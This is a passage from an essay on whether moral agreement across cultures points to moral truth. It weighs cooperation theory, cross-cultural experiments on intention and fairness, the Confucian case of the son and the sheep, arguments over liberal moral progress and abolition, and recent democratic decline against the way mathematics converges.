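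The philosopher David Wong thought that morality also includes ideals of a worthwhile life. His examples were personal autonomy and the Confucian appreciation of ritual, which people value partly for its grace and beauty. Curry and colleagues agreed that a fulfilling life involves more than cooperation, but said that, according to their theory, only its cooperative goals are moral. A Confucian might say that performing a ritual gracefully is part of being a good person. Curry and colleagues use the word "moral" more narrowly than that, which doesn't show that the Confucian is mistaken.

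### A finding or a definition

In their reply, Curry and colleagues say their theory's most straightforward prediction is that, if morals are what people call solutions to problems of cooperation, people will call those solutions moral. Stated this way, the prediction is close to true by definition. A recent paper on *a morality evolutionary game theory can model* makes a related point about the whole approach and calls for more careful treatment of what such models are supposed to explain.

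The list of seven still yields a real prediction, because it comes from biology and game theory, not from asking people what they approve of. The philosopher John Locke wrote in 1690 that almost every moral principle was condemned by some society. If he had been right about these seven, the survey should have found societies that thought it bad to help a brother or return a favour.

The survey didn't test the much bolder converse claim, that everything people call moral is a form of cooperation. In the records, the researchers also came across moral views about hard work, honesty, chastity, hospitality and the wishes of gods, which they left for future research. The Morality-as-Cooperation Lab says it has yet to explain sympathy, honesty, purity and liberty, and asks whether there might be more to morality than cooperation.

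Language partly shields even the narrower prediction from counterexamples. Condemnation is part of the meaning of "theft", "betrayal" and "cowardice", so an ethnographer who sees young men take a rival clan's cattle to general applause may well call it a raid rather than theft. Curry and colleagues searched for paragraphs with words such as "loyalty", "betray", "brave", "coward" and "steal", so they were likely to find passages in which the writer had chosen a word that matched the local verdict. Most of the paragraphs came from the subject index, but the archive's description of its ethics category also mentions loyalty, courage, cowardice and "flouting of kinship obligations".

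The theory's treatment of exceptions also protects it from refutation. According to the theory, people will condemn cooperation only when it interferes with some larger form of cooperation, as when thieves work loyally together to rob a bank. This claim is testable if researchers can measure which form is larger without looking at what people condemn. Otherwise, any exception can be reclassified as a conflict between values. Indifference to a form of cooperation couldn't count against the theory either, because the coding scheme had no category for it. The authors say they would have noticed any explicit cases and there were none. But a society with no ideal of bravery, such as the !Kung, could have appeared only as missing data.

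A fairer test would describe conduct in neutral terms, such as "took an animal that another household was keeping", and record the local reaction separately. The property rule would probably do worse on such a test, since many societies admired a skilful thief. Helping kin should do better, because a description such as "She fed her brother's children" contains no verdict. When ethnographers report that people praised such conduct, the approval is a finding, not part of the description.

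## Where moral agreement gives out

Most societies in the 60-society survey approved of respecting property, but societies that share this rule can still disagree about how it applies. They can differ on whether it protects strangers, whether someone who picks up the wrong bag by mistake has broken it, and whether a man should report his own father for theft. They can also differ on how important it is, since some may care as much about chastity or diet as about stealing. How much they really agree depends on how they answer these questions.

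### Whether a mistake is a breach

Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, came close to the fairer test, which is to describe conduct neutrally and record how people react. They told short stories to 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of foragers, herders or gardeners, and the other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural Western community. In one story, a man takes another person's bag, deliberately or because he thinks it is his. Other versions didn't state his intention but gave him a motive to steal the bag, such as valuables inside, or a reason not to. Other stories involved hitting someone, poisoning a village well and breaking a food taboo. Listeners rated how bad the act was, whether the man deserved punishment and what people would think of him.

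Overall, a deliberate or motivated act multiplied the odds of a harsher rating by five. For example, if half of the listeners would give an accident a certain rating or a harsher one, about 83% would do so for a deliberate act.

The effect of intention was largest in the two Western communities, and there was no significant overall effect among the Himba of southern Africa or on the Fijian island of Yasawa. The effect varied about three times as much between societies for theft as for poisoning or hitting, and it did not vary for the food taboo, where intention made little difference to anyone. So people disagreed most about how far a mistake excuses the culprit in the case of property, the rule with the best coverage in the 60-society survey.

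The ten societies did agree on some specifics. People in all of them judged a man less harshly for hitting someone if he was defending himself or trying to get at a bucket to put out a fire. His sincere belief in hitting weak people to toughen them up did not lessen the blame in any society. They disagreed about insanity, which was a good excuse in Los Angeles but no excuse on Yasawa.

The anthropologist Dan Sperber, in *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, doubts that these ratings are comparable. Yasawans gave all four kinds of wrongdoing similarly mild ratings, and he suggests they may have thought they were supposed to point to the middle of the scale. The theft story was also about strangers, whereas Yasawans know nearly everyone around them. Barrett replied that differences in interpretation might account for some, much or even all of the variation. But Yasawans did use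 the scale to excuse self-defence, so they weren't simply pointing to the middle.

A second experiment suggests the Yasawan result is real. According to *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, McNamara and colleagues found that indigenous Fijians on Yasawa judged accidental harms more harshly than Indo-Fijians and North Americans did. Prompting people to focus on a character's thoughts also affected the Yasawans' judgments more than the others'. The Yasawans could evidently consider intentions but may not do so by default, in a region where custom sometimes discourages speculation about other people's reasons.

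The psychologist Hugo Mercier, in *Cultural variation in the mitigation of moral judgments*, emphasises that intention counted to some extent even on Yasawa. Barrett and colleagues agree that reasons for acting play some part everywhere, and reject only the stronger claim that this part is much the same everywhere. Kupfer and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, argue that people give intentions more weight when blaming than when praising, because punishment is burdensome and can provoke retaliation. If so, Barrett's stories, which were all about apparent wrongdoing, tested intention where it should matter most.

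### How much is a fair share

The 60-society survey had little evidence about fairness, but economic experiments can measure it. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. If both players were purely selfish, the first would offer the smallest possible amount and the second would accept it. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, had 564 pairs play the game in fifteen small-scale societies. Each pair played anonymously and only once, with at least a day's wages at stake.

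In industrialised societies, the average offer is usually 40–50% of the money. In the fifteen small-scale societies, it ranged from about 25% among the Quichua and Machiguenga of South America to 57% in Lamalera, Indonesia. An even split was the most common offer in only about half the societies.

Responses to offers varied too. The Tsimane of Bolivia accepted all 70 offers, although nearly half were for 30% or less. The Hadza of Tanzania rejected 43% of offers of a fifth or less. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea rejected offers above half nearly as often as offers below it, which would make sense if a large gift put the receiver in debt.

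No society's behavior fully matched the selfish model's predictions, so some departure from pure selfishness may be universal. But people's offers don't necessarily reflect their moral views. Someone might offer half because it seems right, or because a lower offer might be rejected.

Questionnaires about fairness can miss disagreement over what the word means. Atari, Haidt and colleagues, in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), surveyed 840 people in the United States and India. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) On the fairness scale of an older questionnaire, Americans averaged 3.59 and Indians 3.56. When asked whether fairness in dividing a bonus means giving everyone the same amount, Americans averaged 2.11 and Indians 3.02. Indians also agreed slightly more that the biggest contributors should get the most (3.96 against 3.73), so they may just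 have been more inclined to agree with statements. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because the gap on equal shares is four times as large.

The researchers therefore replaced fairness with two scales, one for equality and one for proportionality (rewarding people according to what they contribute). In a further study of 3,902 people in 19 nations, Atari and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.21 between the two. People who care about one kind of fairness are therefore only slightly more likely to care about the other.

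### Whom the rules protect

*Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* reports that adults in five small-scale and two large-scale societies tended to condemn a wrong less if it happened long ago or far away, or if local authorities thought it acceptable. Sperber quotes a report that Yasawans find it more acceptable to steal from luxury resorts than from people in their own village.

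Purzycki, Pisor and colleagues, in *The Cognitive and Cultural Foundations of Moral Behavior* (2018), looked for partiality in people's behaviour. At eight field sites, they left each player alone with 30 coins, a die and two cups. In one game the first cup was for the player, and in another it was for someone in the player's community. The second cup was always for a distant stranger of the same religion. For each coin, players chose a cup in their heads and rolled the die, which determined whether the coin went into that cup or the other. Honest play would put about 15 coins in each cup. Across the sites, players tended to favour themselves and their own communities, although some of them may have thought this was wrong.

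Favouring one's own group may well be universal, but it isn't moral agreement in the ordinary sense. If two neighbouring villages each condemn stealing from their own people but tolerate stealing from outsiders, their rules have the same form, yet they will disagree about every theft between them.

### A father, a son and a sheep

The *Analects*, a collection of sayings attributed to Confucius, contains a famous case of two duties in conflict. In Huang's (2017) translation in *Why an Upright Son Does Not Disclose His Father Stealing a Sheep*, a governor boasts of an upright man in his village who testified against his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius replies that in his village fathers do not disclose their sons' wrongdoing, nor sons their fathers', and that uprightness lies in this. The two men disagree about which duty comes first, though neither defends stealing and the governor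 doesn't deny that sons owe their fathers something.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Ethics* points out that Confucius's reply leaves open whether a son should cover up his father's crime however serious it is, and whether he should compensate the victim. Huang argues that keeping quiet allows the son to correct his father. Confucius may never have given this reply. Weingarten (2014), in *Delinquent Fathers and Philology*, argues that the passage most likely derives from a version in another early text.

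Xunzi, a Confucian of the third century BC, was more explicit about priorities. *Way of the Son*, a chapter of the *Xunzi* available on the Chinese Text Project, treats filial piety at home as a minor virtue and following what is right over one's father as a great one. In this chapter, a good son disobeys if obeying would endanger his parents, disgrace them or make them behave like beasts. Some scholars think disciples recorded the chapter.

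Xunzi doesn't mention the sheep there, so we have to infer his answer. He would clearly forbid the son to help steal it, and the chapter also praises sons who argue with their fathers. Whether he would want the son to testify is less clear, because testifying would disgrace the father, and preventing disgrace is one of the reasons he gives for disobeying a father. If Huang is right about Confucius, both philosophers might want the son to say nothing in public and urge his father to put things right, but the governor would still disagree with them.

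The 60-society survey found approval of both respecting property and helping kin but could not show which takes priority when they conflict. Its seven values can be ranked in 5,040 orders, and a society with any of those rankings could approve of all seven. The same problem arises when saving lives conflicts with not killing. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports that a horticultural population in Nicaragua readily accepted utilitarian answers to trolley problems, imaginary dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several.

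### Which matters are moral

Researchers disagree about whether some of these topics belong to morality. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Morality* describes a debate about acts that don't seem to harm anyone, such as eating disapproved food or privately thinking badly of someone. Atari and colleagues measured one such area, purity, with statements on topics including chastity, virginity before marriage and foul language. National averages ranged from 2.51 in Ireland to 4.19 in Egypt on a five-point scale.

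National averages varied most for purity, with a standard deviation of 0.54, compared with 0.40 for loyalty and 0.31 for care. Loyalty had a slightly wider range, but only because Japan scored unusually low on it, and standard deviation depends less on a single country. Purity was also most closely associated with a nation's cultural distance from the United States. However, the purity scale was the only one that failed the researchers' test of whether people in different countries answer the questions comparably, so the exact gaps are uncertain. People within a typical country also differed more from one another than the national averages did.

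Purzycki and colleagues did without a fixed set of values and asked about 650 people to list up to five behaviours that make someone good and up to five that make someone bad. In a list of five, the first item scored 1, the second 0.8 and so on, and an item that someone left out scored 0. The highest average scores at each site, leaving out general answers such as "good behaviour", went to these items:

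| Site | Good person | Bad person |
|---|---|---|
| Coastal Tanna, Vanuatu | generous | theft |
| Inland Tanna, Vanuatu | hospitable | theft |
| Hadza, Tanzania | loving | murder |
| Lovu, Fiji | honest | theft |
| Yasawa, Fiji | goes to church | theft |
| Mauritius | speaks well | violence |
| Marajó, Brazil | helpful | ignorance or arrogance |
| Tyva Republic, Russia | honest | dishonesty |

Theft was the most prominent specific fault overall, named by 36% of people, and it was fairly prominent everywhere except Marajó. People agreed less about what makes someone good. Among those who also played the coin game, 53% of people in Lovu listed honesty, compared with one of 76 in inland Tanna. This suggests different priorities, though people who left honesty out may still care about it, since the list had only five places.

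Galton's problem also appears in these lists. Speaking politely ranked high in both Mauritius and Lovu, and the people surveyed at both sites were of Indian descent. Purzycki and colleagues suggest that the two groups may have inherited this value from a common source.

### One principle in different circumstances

Universalists, who hold that people everywhere share the same basic moral principles, can accept nearly all of these findings. The same principle should produce different rules where circumstances or factual beliefs differ, so comparing rules will exaggerate moral disagreement. Two doctors who both want to cure their patients will prescribe different drugs in a malarial swamp and on a cold mountain, and a doctor who has never heard of germs may do something useless or harmful. People may likewise disagree about the death penalty, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,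 because they disagree about its effects. Universalists therefore predict that people with the same beliefs, in the same circumstances, would agree.

This reply works best for purity. Atari and colleagues cite research on Brahmins in India who thought it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death, because they believed that death brings pollution. Someone who believed this could reach the same verdict out of ordinary concern for other people. Purity scores also differed greatly by religion, averaging 3.94 among Muslims, 3.21 among Christians and 2.45 among people with no religion. But religions teach values as well as beliefs about the world, so these averages don't show that the beliefs cause the differences.

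The reply also partly explains the results of the ultimatum game. Henrich and colleagues ranked the fifteen societies by how much cooperation benefits people in their way of life. The seven lowest-ranked societies offered 34% on average, and the other eight offered 43%. Circumstances may matter within a single people too, since the Hadza offered 40% in a big camp and 27% in small ones. During the game, however, everyone was in much the same situation, dividing a windfall with an anonymous partner. Universalists therefore have to suppose that players followed habits suited to their daily lives. Such habits could explain the different offers, but they wouldn't show that the players shared a principle of fairness.

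Barrett's results are harder to explain in this way. Barrett and colleagues speculate that large societies, where outsiders often judge disputes on explicit standards of evidence, developed more elaborate rules about motives. In some societies, a whole kin group answers for what one member does. People who thought they couldn't know someone else's mind would also have good reason to judge by results. But some listeners were told outright that the man had taken the bag by mistake, so if they believed the story, they had no need to guess what he was thinking.

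The reply is weakest on the sheep case and on partiality. The governor and Confucius don't dispute any facts about the theft. A universalist could say that both value family and public justice, but those shared values are compatible with either answer. Two villages that tolerate raids on each other may also know how much the raids hurt. The thefts from resorts may be an exception, because Yasawans traditionally redistribute goods according to need and may be applying the same rule to wealthy outsiders.

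Philosophers have looked for moral disagreements that would remain even if people shared the same non-moral beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1954 study in which Richard Brandt found that the Hopi and white Americans differed in basic moral attitudes. He didn't think their non-moral beliefs could explain the differences. Michele Moody-Adams has criticised the study.

The encyclopedia also discusses work by Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett on the "culture of honor" among white people in the American South, which permits harsh responses even to minor insults. They trace it to settlers descended from herders, for whom a reputation for violence deterred cattle thieves. But the attitude persists among people who have no cattle. Circumstances can explain how an attitude began without making it a correct application of a principle everyone shares.

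### Making a theorem precise

Mathematical results can depend on circumstances as well. The relation a² + b² = c² fails on the surface of a globe. A triangle that runs from the North Pole to the equator, a quarter of the way around it, and back to the Pole has three right angles and three equal sides, so the relation would make 2 equal to 1. A geometer can fix this by requiring the triangle to be flat, and this condition creates no disagreement among the traditions that knew the relation. Euclid's definition of a right angle, which the Babylonian scribes lacked, creates none either, because it doesn't invalidate any of their correct calculations.

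Making terms precise can also reveal a difference in mathematics. The series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … has no sum under the usual definition, because its running total keeps switching between 1 and 0. Under another definition, which averages the running totals, its sum is 1/2. Mathematicians may disagree about which axioms are true, but people who use these two definitions can accept both results once they say which definition they mean. The Mādhava-Leibniz series adds up to π/4 under both definitions.

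The governor and Confucius could likewise define two kinds of uprightness, one that requires a son to testify and one that requires him to keep quiet. They could then agree about which acts satisfy each definition, but the son would still have to decide whether to testify.

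## The historical shift towards liberal values

Every society may have had a rule against theft from the start, whereas mathematicians in Kerala had to discover their series. The closest moral counterpart to a mathematical discovery is a change of mind that many societies go through, and the best-known candidate is the turn against slavery, torture and the subjection of women. If each society had independently discovered that these practices were wrong, ethics would have a record of discovery like that of mathematics.

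### From moral progress to moral truth

Huemer (2016) argues in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* that something close to this has happened. By "liberal" he means a broad outlook, not a political party. Liberals in this sense recognise people as moral equals, respect individual dignity and oppose gratuitous coercion and violence.

Huemer cites changes in punishment, violence, slavery and voting rights. Medieval governments executed people for offences such as stealing cabbages, and tortured suspected witches until they named others. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Aristotle called the just acquisition of slaves a kind of hunting or war, but slavery is now illegal in every country. Women began to win the vote in many countries around 1920. Huemer finds it hard to think of any issue on which attitudes have become less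 liberal.

Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, restates the argument in steps:

1. Across cultures, people have been converging on liberal practices and values on many separate issues.
2. Moral realism predicts convergence.
3. Antirealism, which denies that there are objective moral truths or that anyone knows them, predicts divergence.
4. Either people became more liberal on each issue for cultural reasons that had nothing to do with moral truth, or they became more liberal because liberalism is true.
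5. Given steps 2 and 3, the second explanation is better.
6. Therefore liberal realism is true.

Huemer spends much of his paper arguing against debunking explanations of this shift, starting with genetic ones. If liberal values had always helped people to leave descendants, they should have appeared long before recorded history. If they never helped, natural selection explains only the illiberal values of the past, which a liberal realist can readily accept. If they began to help only recently, selection has not had time to spread them. The United States abolished its segregation laws in the 1960s, and there is no reason to think that racists had started having fewer children. Huemer also considers a hypothetical gene that makes people liberal when they are rich and secure, but points out that past aristocrats were both and still oppressed everyone else.

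Culture can change much faster than genes, but that doesn't explain why so many cultures changed in the same direction. If slavery ended because it didn't suit industrial economies, then torture must have become less acceptable for a different reason, and women must have gained the vote for yet another. Huemer thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if unrelated causes had produced changes that fit together so well.

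His own explanation is that reformers drive the shift. They see moral errors slightly more clearly than their neighbours do, but hardly anyone can think far beyond their own culture. John Locke, for example, argued against religious persecution but would not tolerate atheists. Once people had accepted Locke's position, later reformers could more easily see that atheists deserved toleration too. He thinks reformers tend to win because they are less biased than their opponents and more likely to be writers, professors or leaders.

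This leaves the problem of how the injustice of slavery could help to explain its abolition, since injustice can't cause anything. Huemer answers that the injustice makes abolition predictable. Moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, and slavery is seriously unjust, so people would probably come to see it as seriously unjust. People tend to abolish what they see that way, so they would probably abolish it. He adds that people know some mathematical facts even though those facts don't cause anything either.

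The comparison with mathematics is a fair answer to anyone who thinks knowledge always requires a causal link to the facts, but it doesn't support the claim that moral beliefs become more accurate. Mādhava's value of π agrees with values that other people calculated by different methods. To judge whether the moral beliefs of 2000 were more accurate than those of 1700, people have to use some moral standard, probably the one they grew up with. If the first premise said only that moral beliefs tend to become more like ours, the explanation would predict abolition equally well.

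### Agreement reached through argument

The philosopher Michael Smith made an earlier version of the case in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He notes that people once disagreed deeply about slavery, workers' rights and democracy, and that moral argument helped to end those disagreements. He thinks the best explanation is that people were converging on "a set of extremely unobvious a priori moral truths", meaning truths that reasoning alone can establish. He therefore expects fully rational people to resolve many of today's disagreements too. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* (Hassan 2019) quotes and criticises this argument.

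Smith's version has the advantage of naming a process that often leads people to the truth, namely argument. Hassan replies that people can also come to agree for "arational" reasons, which have nothing to do with the merits of a view. In an experiment from the 1930s, people in a dark room gave very different reports of how a spot of light was moving, but their reports converged once they had to describe the movement to a group. People living under occupation have often been in a poor position to answer the occupiers' arguments. In other cases, nobody needs to argue. From the seventh century, non-Muslims in Islamic states had to pay a special tax, which gave them a reason to convert. Scandinavia became Christian between the eighth and twelfth centuries, partly because conversion brought political advantages and access to Christian wealth.

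The conversions to Islam and Christianity are the best of these examples, because they changed the values of whole regions for centuries. The two religions contradict each other on some points, so at least one of these convergences must have been partly on something false. Conformity is a weaker rival to Huemer's explanation, because it can explain why people in a group end up with the same opinion about slavery, but not why that opinion is so often that slavery is wrong.

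Hassan recognises that antirealists need to explain the direction of change. One possibility he offers is Nietzsche's account, in which oppressed people came to value equality and compassion out of resentment, and because these values protected them from the strong. Hassan claims that the mere possibility of such explanations undermines the realist argument. That is too strong, because a rival explanation that is possible but unlikely only slightly weakens the evidence for realism. But he is right that realists need historical evidence that argument caused the change and that people accepted the arguments for good reasons. He also draws on the philosopher J. L. Mackie to explain why agreement in science is more impressive than agreement about morals. Scientists who disagree about a hypothesis can usually agree on what evidence would settle the matter, whereas people who disagree about morals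 often can't.

### Explanations without moral truth

Hopster tries to explain the coincidence by showing that the trends were connected. Slavery was often a racist practice, so campaigns against slavery and racism overlapped. Decolonisation helped democracy spread, and India's independence movement inspired others. Governments negotiated the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights through the United Nations, soon after a war that had affected most of them. This is Galton's problem again, because the issues, like the countries, are not independent cases. Many societies also became richer, healthier and better connected over the same period, which gave them similar problems to solve.

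Hopster thinks a desire for consistency helped reform spread from one group to the next. For example, a dog owner who condemns dog fighting may find it hard to defend factory farming when a vegetarian friend asks what the difference is. This explanation fits campaigns that demanded existing rights for people who had been left out. But the dog owner could also become consistent by deciding that dog fighting is acceptable. Hopster acknowledges that consistency can make people less inclusive and relies on other influences, such as the lessons of the world wars, to explain why they usually became more inclusive.

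Cofnas attributes the direction of this shift to self-interest, since most people dislike being bullied. No recorded group of nomadic foragers lets one man give direct orders to another, and all of them have strict rules about sharing food. After farming began about 10,000 years ago, larger populations needed leaders and could support armies, and hierarchical societies killed or absorbed their egalitarian neighbours. Majorities have pushed back when they could, and one group's success has encouraged others. In 1780 an enslaved woman called Bett heard a public reading of the new Massachusetts constitution, which declared that all men are born free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won.

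The other part of Cofnas's explanation is that effective states suppress violence. In one comparison of pre-Columbian American skeletons, 13.4% of those from hunter-gatherers showed signs of violent injury, compared with 2.7% of those from the Inca, Aztec and Maya states. People who live in peace become more sensitive to violence and empathise more easily with outsiders, whom they have less reason to fear. Cofnas argues that empathy evolved because it led people to help their relatives and those who would return the favour, so it would turn people against slavery whether or not slavery was objectively wrong. Some realists reply that empathy is how people perceive moral truths, but he thinks it is up to them to show this.

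This account is most convincing about violence. The murder rate in the United States has fallen by about half since the 1990s, although Americans were already firmly against murder. People in violent societies often want peace too. A Yanomamö warrior in South America told an anthropologist, "We are tired of fighting", but said his people couldn't trust their enemies. So a fall in killing is poor evidence that people have discovered killing is wrong.

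If Cofnas is right about foragers, the spread of hierarchy after farming was also a long convergence that affected many societies and many areas of life. Anyone who takes convergence as evidence of truth, regardless of its cause, would have to count this spread as evidence that hierarchy was right. Huemer could reply that hierarchy spread through conquest, not insight. That would be a good reply, but he would then also need to show how liberal values spread.

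Self-interest does less to explain why people campaign for those who can't threaten them. Tens of thousands of people in Britain signed petitions against the slave trade within a year of the campaign's start, and concern for animals has grown although animals can't protest. Empathy has to explain these cases, but it isn't obvious why a disposition that evolved for helping relatives and partners should extend to strangers across an ocean. This extension may be a side effect. In his thesis, *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, Cofnas (2020) grants that all such explanations are speculative accounts of how a belief could have arisen, but argues that they are still enough to make moral facts unnecessary and that we should prefer the simpler theory.

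The convergence is also narrower than Huemer's definition of liberalism suggests. Cofnas points out that the US government spends less than 1% of its budget on foreign aid. In a 2017 survey of likely American voters, 57% thought the government spent too much on it and only 6% thought it spent too little. Many societies now accept that their own citizens are equals, but none treats foreigners as equals when distributing its resources. One would expect this if citizens had won better treatment for themselves, whereas a realist has to call the unequal treatment of foreigners an error that reformers have yet to correct.

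### Self-interest as a source of moral truth

Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, accepts that Cofnas has defeated the argument for moral truths that hold regardless of what anyone wants. But some philosophers, including Thomas Hobbes, have held that moral truths are facts about how people can best achieve their own ends. If they are right, people who follow their enlightened self-interest are tracking moral truth, and Cofnas's history supports a kind of realism. Oppressed people gain from equality, and their resistance makes oppression less advantageous to their oppressors, so over generations even the oppressors have reason to accept more liberal rules. Arvan adds that versions of this theory describe different mechanisms, such as bargaining or caution about an uncertain future, so historical evidence could favour one version over another.

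The position is coherent, but it gives up Huemer's intended conclusion that slavery is wrong regardless of anyone's aims. Arvan concedes that some kings and slaveholders may benefit from oppression all their lives, and that this raises the question of whether moral requirements apply to everyone. The theory also gives a powerful group little reason to treat a permanently helpless group well, unless the powerful already care about them.

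### How abolition spread

Slavery looks like Huemer's strongest case, because every country has now banned it. His chart gives abolition dates for 49 countries. Gapminder's *Legal Slavery v1*, which aimed to find the earliest date for every country, reports that a similar graph by the psychologist Steven Pinker used 64 abolitions from a Wikipedia list. A longer list of dates makes the trend clearer, but it doesn't show how many countries abolished slavery independently.

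The modern abolition movement began in Britain and North America. The Acton Institute describes abolition of the slave trade as an eccentric view that suddenly won a mass following in both places in the 1780s. Britain and the United States both legislated against the trade in 1807. Campaigners in the two countries shared ideas through transatlantic Quaker networks, so it is safer to treat the two campaigns as one case, like Gregory and Leibniz.

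Other places took different routes:

- **Revolt.** Enslaved people in Haiti rose up in 1791 and ended slavery there themselves. They hardly needed a moral discovery to know that they wanted to be free. The textbook chapter *Independence and Abolition* explains that colonial elites elsewhere in the Americas wondered whether independence would bring a revolution like Haiti's or, as in the United States, leave slavery in place.
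- **Pressure and imitation.** Britain and its allies in the cause "cajoled or coerced" the other European imperial powers into ending the trade, in the Acton Institute's words. British ideas and money helped to build the movement in France, and the British navy intervened against the Brazilian trade in 1850.
- **Imperial law.** Many colonies received abolition from the power that ruled them. They now appear in lists of dates as separate countries.
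- **Local rulers.** Several African rulers passed laws against slavery or the slave trade before Europeans colonised their territories. Local intellectuals, formerly enslaved people and some members of slave-owning families influenced them, but so did foreigners.

Public debate started abolition in one well-documented case, and perhaps a handful of other cases, mostly in Africa, were partly independent. Most of the remaining abolitions involved pressure, conquest or imitation, though an exact count would require judging the main cause in each country. Copied bans add no evidence of convergence, so the two independent mathematical discoveries in Kerala and Europe are better evidence than nearly 200 national bans with a largely common origin.

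Huemer can reply that he never says societies must discover moral truths in isolation. Astronomers in Japan and Egypt agree about the age of the Earth because they have seen the same evidence, not because each country worked it out alone. Abolition could have spread in the same way, with people recognising a good argument when they heard one. This probably did happen to some extent, since former colonies could have restored slavery after independence and none has a law permitting it today. But a government that abolished slavery under pressure from a foreign navy may not have been persuaded that slavery was wrong, and restoring it would now bring international condemnation.

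Historians also dispute how much moral insight contributed to the original British abolition. Eric Williams argued that the slave colonies had become a burden on Britain's economy, and that "Overproduction in 1807 demanded abolition" (quoted in The New York Review of Books). But trade with the Atlantic slave economies remained the most dynamic part of England's overseas trade until 1850, and slaves did many jobs that industrialisation didn't threaten, such as domestic service. Hopster, drawing on work by Nigel Pleasants, makes the more modest claim that people had argued against slavery long before, but campaigns succeeded only when wage labour offered a workable alternative. This explains the timing better than moral insight alone does, while still giving moral argument an important role.

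The philosopher William MacAskill denies that abolition was inevitable, according to 80,000 Hours' introduction to an interview with the historian Christopher Brown. Whether he is right is hard to know, because the modern abolitions were essentially one wave. We cannot observe whether a later campaign would have succeeded if the campaign of the 1780s had failed.

### Whether the shift has continued

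In 2016 Huemer wrote that democracy "appears poised to take over the globe". Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, find that it has since retreated. Their main measure is the Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines free and fair elections with checks on the government and equal civil liberties. The average country's score peaked at 0.41 in 2012 and has fallen by 10%, to its 1995 level. When larger populations count for more, the average peaked at 0.39 in 2003 and has fallen by 30%, to its 1978 level. Other figures in the report changed sharply over two decades:

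| | 2005 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries becoming more democratic | 27 | 18 |
| Countries becoming more autocratic | 12 | 44 |
| Countries where freedom of expression is getting worse | 7 | 44 |
| Share of people living in democracies | 50% | 26% |

Nord and colleagues also report that torture of political opponents is worsening substantially in 33 countries. The population figures depend heavily on a few large countries, such as India, which the report classes as an autocracy. More importantly, the index measures institutions, and a government can become more autocratic while most of its citizens still want democracy.

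National averages moved apart on 27 of 40 values in the World Values Survey, which questioned people in 76 countries more than once between 1981 and 2022. The standard deviation of national averages on whether homosexuality is justifiable grew by 141%. Between each country's first and latest surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. On the values that diverged most, people in Europe, the Americas and Oceania generally became more liberal, while averages in Asia and Africa stayed about the same. The divergence has slowed in recent years.

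Huemer's argument needs convergence, and a prediction that convergence will resume is not yet evidence of it. A realist could say that some societies are ahead and the rest will follow, and two decades of democratic decline are short compared with the centuries Huemer has in mind. But the decline is less surprising on the view in Cofnas's thesis that a society's prevailing norms depend largely on which groups have power.

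The end of slavery has lasted better. Herre, Ortiz-Ospina and Roser (2026), of Our World in Data, compiled dates for the end of large-scale forced labour, meaning that it was common and that authorities tolerated, enabled or imposed it. Almost all countries have ended it, often surprisingly recently. Huemer wanted to explain why slavery, torture and dictatorship declined together, but over the past two decades they have not moved together.

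## What explains each convergence

People who lived far apart may have reached the same result because it is true and they could detect that, because they faced the same practical problem, or because human minds are built alike. A count of finds and misses can't separate these explanations, but they make different predictions about some other things:

| Explanation | Wrong answers | Details with no practical use | When two traditions meet |
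|---|---|---|---|
| People detect a truth | Errors vary between groups, and checking removes them | Agreement extends to these details | People test each other's results and keep the ones that pass |
| People share a practical problem | Groups share errors that do little harm | Agreement stops where usefulness does | People keep whatever works, sometimes in two versions |
| Human minds are alike | Groups share errors that come naturally | Agreement extends to whatever suits human minds | Each side finds the other's ideas familiar, including the mistakes |

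Early mathematicians shared a wrong answer. Babylonian scribes calculated the area of a circle by squaring the circumference and dividing by 12, which amounts to taking π as 3, and the *Nine Chapters* gives the same rule. For a round field with a circumference of 30, the rule gives an area of 75, while the true figure is about 71.6. That is close enough for most farming, so practical need explains the shared error well. It doesn't explain why people who cared about π beyond its uses kept approaching the same number. Archimedes in Greece and Liu Hui in China later used many-sided polygons to get about 3.14, and Mādhava went on to 11 decimal places.

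The convergence of the Kerala and European traditions also fits the first explanation. British officials argued about where the series for π came from, but anyone could check that it was correct by adding up the terms.

Shared psychology probably matters most at the start of mathematics. Humans and other animals have an evolved ability to detect how many things are in front of them (De Cruz 2016). This may help explain why people everywhere find small numbers easy, but it is hard to see how it could lead anyone to a triangle with sides of 12,709, 13,500 and 18,541 if the Pythagorean relation were false.

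The moral evidence looks different. Identifying a shared moral error requires a moral standard, but if slavery is wrong, as Huemer's argument assumes, many separate societies agreed on a wrong answer for thousands of years. The error benefited the people in power, as one would expect if interests shaped the agreement. Societies also agree less on details, such as whether a man who takes the wrong bag by mistake deserves blame. When societies with different morals met, armies, taxes and trade often influenced the outcome as much as argument did.

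The philosopher J. L. Mackie thought that moral codes reflect ways of life. In his example, people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is compatible with the existence of moral facts. But if the same kind of explanation covers the moral rules that societies share, their agreement doesn't support moral realism. The seven cooperation problems are a good candidate for what those ways of life have in common, along with universal human feelings such as attachment to children.

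### How strangers can settle a dispute

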